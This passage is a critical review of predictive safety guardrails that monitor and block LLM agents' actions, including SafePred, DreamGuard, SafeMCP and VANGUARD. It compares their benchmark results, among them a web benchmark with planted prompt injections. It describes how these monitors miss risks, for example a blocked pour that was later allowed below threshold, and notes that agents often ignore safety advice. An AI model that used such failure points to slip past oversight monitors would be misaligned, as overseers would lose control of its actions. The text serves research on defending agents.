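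The long-term forecast is a single description rather than a screen-by-screen simulation, which Chen and colleagues consider unreliable, partly because an attacker could change the environment at any point. Their algorithm specifies no fallback policy for when the attempts run out.

SafePred was tested with an agent running GPT-4o on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, a set of web tasks in which attackers plant instructions on the pages the agent reads. HarmonyGuard, the strongest competing method overall, judges only the agent's current step.

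| Guardrail | OS-Harm: rules kept | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: rules kept | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

These gains are large, but few of them concern delayed harm, the main reason to predict. In OS-Harm's 44 tasks with long-term risks, the unguarded agent broke the rules in only three. SafePred prevented all violations in these tasks, as did a general safety prompt, but with the prompt the agent completed just one task. Chen and colleagues give SafePred's completion rate on the 44 tasks as 35%, but that is its rate for all of OS-Harm. Their other figures imply 25%, or 11 tasks. Without long-term prediction, the agent completed 10 and broke the rules in three.

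The forecasts also made little difference to the verdicts on individual steps. SafePred labelled 90.6% of recorded steps correctly, and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Much of the gain in completed tasks probably comes from telling the agent what to do instead. When Chen and colleagues removed the explanation of the risk, the agent still followed every rule on the long-term tasks but completed only 16% of them.

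The results depended heavily on which model made the predictions. Those in the table used Qwen3-Max, a large model. With four of the six predictors that Chen and colleagues tried, the agent kept the rules in 92% to 94% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 19% to 24%, about as many as with no guardrail. Smaller models without special training often mistook reasonable exploration for danger. Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 predictions from larger models. With this predictor, the agent kept the rules in 94% of tasks and completed 23%. SafePred-8B's training examples also came from OS-Harm, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

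With Qwen3-Max, SafePred nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed per task and tripled the average delay.

### DreamGuard: risk scores without written reasoning

DreamGuard predicts the latent state that would follow a proposed action, rather than writing out a forecast. A fixed language model first converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network, which keeps a constant-size summary of the run so far, then predicts the latent state and computes two scores from it.

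The hazard score estimates whether the action would itself cause harm, and the build-up score estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. The build-up score's training target is 1 for a harmful action and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before and 0 for earlier steps. DreamGuard simulates only one step ahead. Its earlier warnings come from training on labelled outcomes, as in the robot monitors that predict failure directly.

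Because early signs are weak, DreamGuard combines the hazard score with two averages of the build-up score:

$$S=1-(1-w_1p_{\text{hazard}})(1-w_2p_{\text{running}})(1-w_3p_{\text{recent}})$$

Here p_running is the average over the whole run so far, p_recent is the average over the last few steps, and the w's are weights. If every weight were 1, scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would combine to 0.79, so several moderate scores can produce a high one. DreamGuard blocks the action if the hazard score passes one threshold and holds it if S passes another. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal calibration on the highest score in each safe run.

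They compared DreamGuard with several guardrails, including SafePred and GuardAgent, both of which reason in text. Each cell gives the share of unsafe runs caught, then the share of safe runs wrongly flagged.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard | SafePred | GuardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96%, 4% | 37%, 44% | 89%, 67% |
| AgentDojo | 77%, 29% | 34%, 5% | 58%, 31% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74%, 14% | 38%, 1% | 46%, 4% |
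| ASSE-Security | 77%, 10% | 15%, 31% | 44%, 22% |
| Seconds per check | 0.02–0.03 | 7.3–19.4 | 5.3–7.0 |

DreamGuard was about 400 times faster than SafePred on average. It did best on SafetyDrift, the benchmark it learned from, but the percentages there are consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. Lin and colleagues kept the same thresholds for the other benchmarks, and the false-alarm rate of 29% on AgentDojo shows that a threshold calibrated on one benchmark can transfer poorly to another.

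SafePred did far worse here than in its developers' tests. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues had given it rules taken from the papers behind each of their benchmarks.

There is some evidence that the forecast itself helps DreamGuard. When Lin and colleagues scored the current latent state instead of the predicted one on ASSE-Security, the share of unsafe runs caught barely changed, but false alarms rose from 10% to 25%.

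In a live test, DreamGuard supervised an agent running GPT-5.1 on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. It raised the safety rate on the unsafe cases from 19% without a guardrail to 73%, but lowered the success rate on the harmless ones from 94% to 90%. TS-Guard, which makes no forecast, reached 67% and 90%, so DreamGuard's advantage was three unsafe cases. The calibration setting for this test permitted alarms in 60% of safe runs, which is a very weak guarantee against false alarms.

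### From prediction to action

Results for a whole guardrail don't show which part of it produced them. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) splits the process into three stages and tests whether using predictions in the decision makes agents safer, whether the predictions are reliable, and whether agents act on what the predictions contain.

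For the decision stage, they ran four language models as agents in three conditions. The agent had no predictor, could consult one but was free to ignore its advice, or had to submit its actions to a predictor that could block them. By default, the same model served as agent and predictor. The table shows scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital office work. Safety measures how well the agent respected limits on tools, data and the flow of information.

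| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: blocking | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

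Blocking made all four agents safer on these tasks, while advice made two safer and two less safe. Zhao and colleagues correctly emphasise that giving predictions a larger role doesn't steadily increase safety, but this is because of the advice results.

Blocking did less well on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. The share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents, by 0.6 to 7.1 percentage points. Runs that avoided harm by leaving the task unfinished don't count toward this share. Unfinished tasks can't explain all of GLM's 7.1-point fall, though, because its overall task success fell by only 4.5 points.

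Some of these differences are probably noise. On the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe success was 22.0% when it could consult the predictor and 27.5% when it couldn't, but it never consulted the predictor, so the content of the forecasts can't have caused the difference. Qwen's safety score on the office tasks also varied from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of results without predictions. Qwen's 8-point gain from blocking and GLM's 10-point gain are less likely to be noise.

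Using a different model as the predictor didn't help. With Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash checking Qwen's actions, blocking added only 2.7 or 3.7 points, and advice again reduced safety. Blocking also used 6.3 times as much text per task as no prediction on the office tasks and 3.2 times as much on the household ones.

For the reliability stage, Zhao and colleagues gave seven language models recorded runs that stopped at a proposed action. Each model had to predict whether that action, or one at a specified later step, would break a rule. The later step could be up to five ahead in office tasks and up to two ahead in household tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested each model with the full rules, with rules extracted from a training set of tasks and, for household tasks, with general safety advice. Under each set of rules, the model judged the chosen step directly in one version of the test and predicted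 the steps in between in another.

Models often missed risks despite high accuracy. If 5 actions in every 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Several models caught a much smaller share of risks beyond the first step, even where their accuracy stayed fairly stable, though that share rose again at later steps in some cases. Neither prediction method was consistently better.

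This test is demanding because a model had to predict both the agent's later actions and their consequences. A shield that checks every action gets another chance to catch a danger at the next step, but that helps little if an earlier action has already done the damage, such as removing the version of Python that the operating system needs.

For the last stage, Zhao and colleagues kept the blocking shield and changed the feedback it used. These are the main results for Qwen on the office tasks:

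| Feedback | Verdict on the action | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | Based on the real result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues report that safety gains can persist when the predictions are corrupted, and conclude that agents don't faithfully use their content. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because four of the five alterations removed, replaced or damaged the explanation but kept the predictor's verdict on whether the action was risky. The shield could still block actions flagged as risky. Qwen lost the advice on how to finish the task safely, and it completed fewer tasks. With Gemini, the same four alterations also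 reduced safety.

Only the reversed prediction changed the verdict. The high safety score in this condition is misleading, because an agent that completes almost nothing has few chances to break a rule. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but 4.7 for completion.

The sandbox is a separate copy of the environment where the shield can try an action and check the result. It made Qwen and GLM no safer than ordinary predictions did, although Gemini's safety rose from 72.2 to 82.4. Testing one action shows exactly what that action does, but it doesn't reveal harm that depends on later actions.

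One household run shows how a block can fail. An agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The shield blocked the action and recommended switching the strip off, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the shield allowed it even though the strip was still live.

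### Advice and the authority to block

Almost all the evidence that prediction protects these agents comes from shields that can block actions, such as SafePred, SafeMCP, VANGUARD and DreamGuard. Their results don't show that an agent would behave more safely if it only received the same forecasts.

The studies of advice suggest that prediction often wouldn't protect these agents. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models try actions first in an exact copy of their environment. The tests measured ability, not safety. Most models performed worse on average with the simulator than without it. Across these and other visual tasks, some models used simulation less than 1% of the time, and models misused about 15% of the predictions. In the office tasks of Zhao and colleagues, agents consulted the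 predictor in only 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%.

The evidence is stronger for letting a predictor block actions, particularly when developers trained it for that purpose. SafeMCP runs on the server that supplies an agent's tools. If an agent seems likely to disable a firewall, the server can withhold the tool for doing so but still let the agent open a single port. A separate check blocks any call that the predictor expects to lead to an unsafe state. When Wang and colleagues tested SafeMCP on 144 tasks with ambiguous or incomplete instructions, the safety score of a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.42 to 0.99 and its usefulness fell from 0.25 to 0.22. For a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but usefulness fell more, from 0.54 to 0.42.

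Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose models as predictors in their blocking tests, so their mixed results may not apply to predictors with this kind of training. But they had no guardrail of their own to promote, whereas SafeMCP and VANGUARD were tested by their own developers.

VANGUARD provides the most direct evidence that forecasting adds protection beyond blocking alone. Across four benchmarks, it cut the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes from 40% to 7%. When Xiong and colleagues removed the forecast at run time on three of the benchmarks, the rate rose from 7.2% to 12.3%. Part of that rise could be an artefact, because VANGUARD was trained to judge actions with a forecast available. But a version never trained to forecast had an even higher rate, 14.9%.

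Accurate forecasts weren't enough on their own. When training rewarded forecasts only for matching what happened next, and not for leading to correct verdicts, the rate was 14.5%. Giving VANGUARD a summary of the true future, which no shield could have in practice, reduced the rate only to 5.2%.
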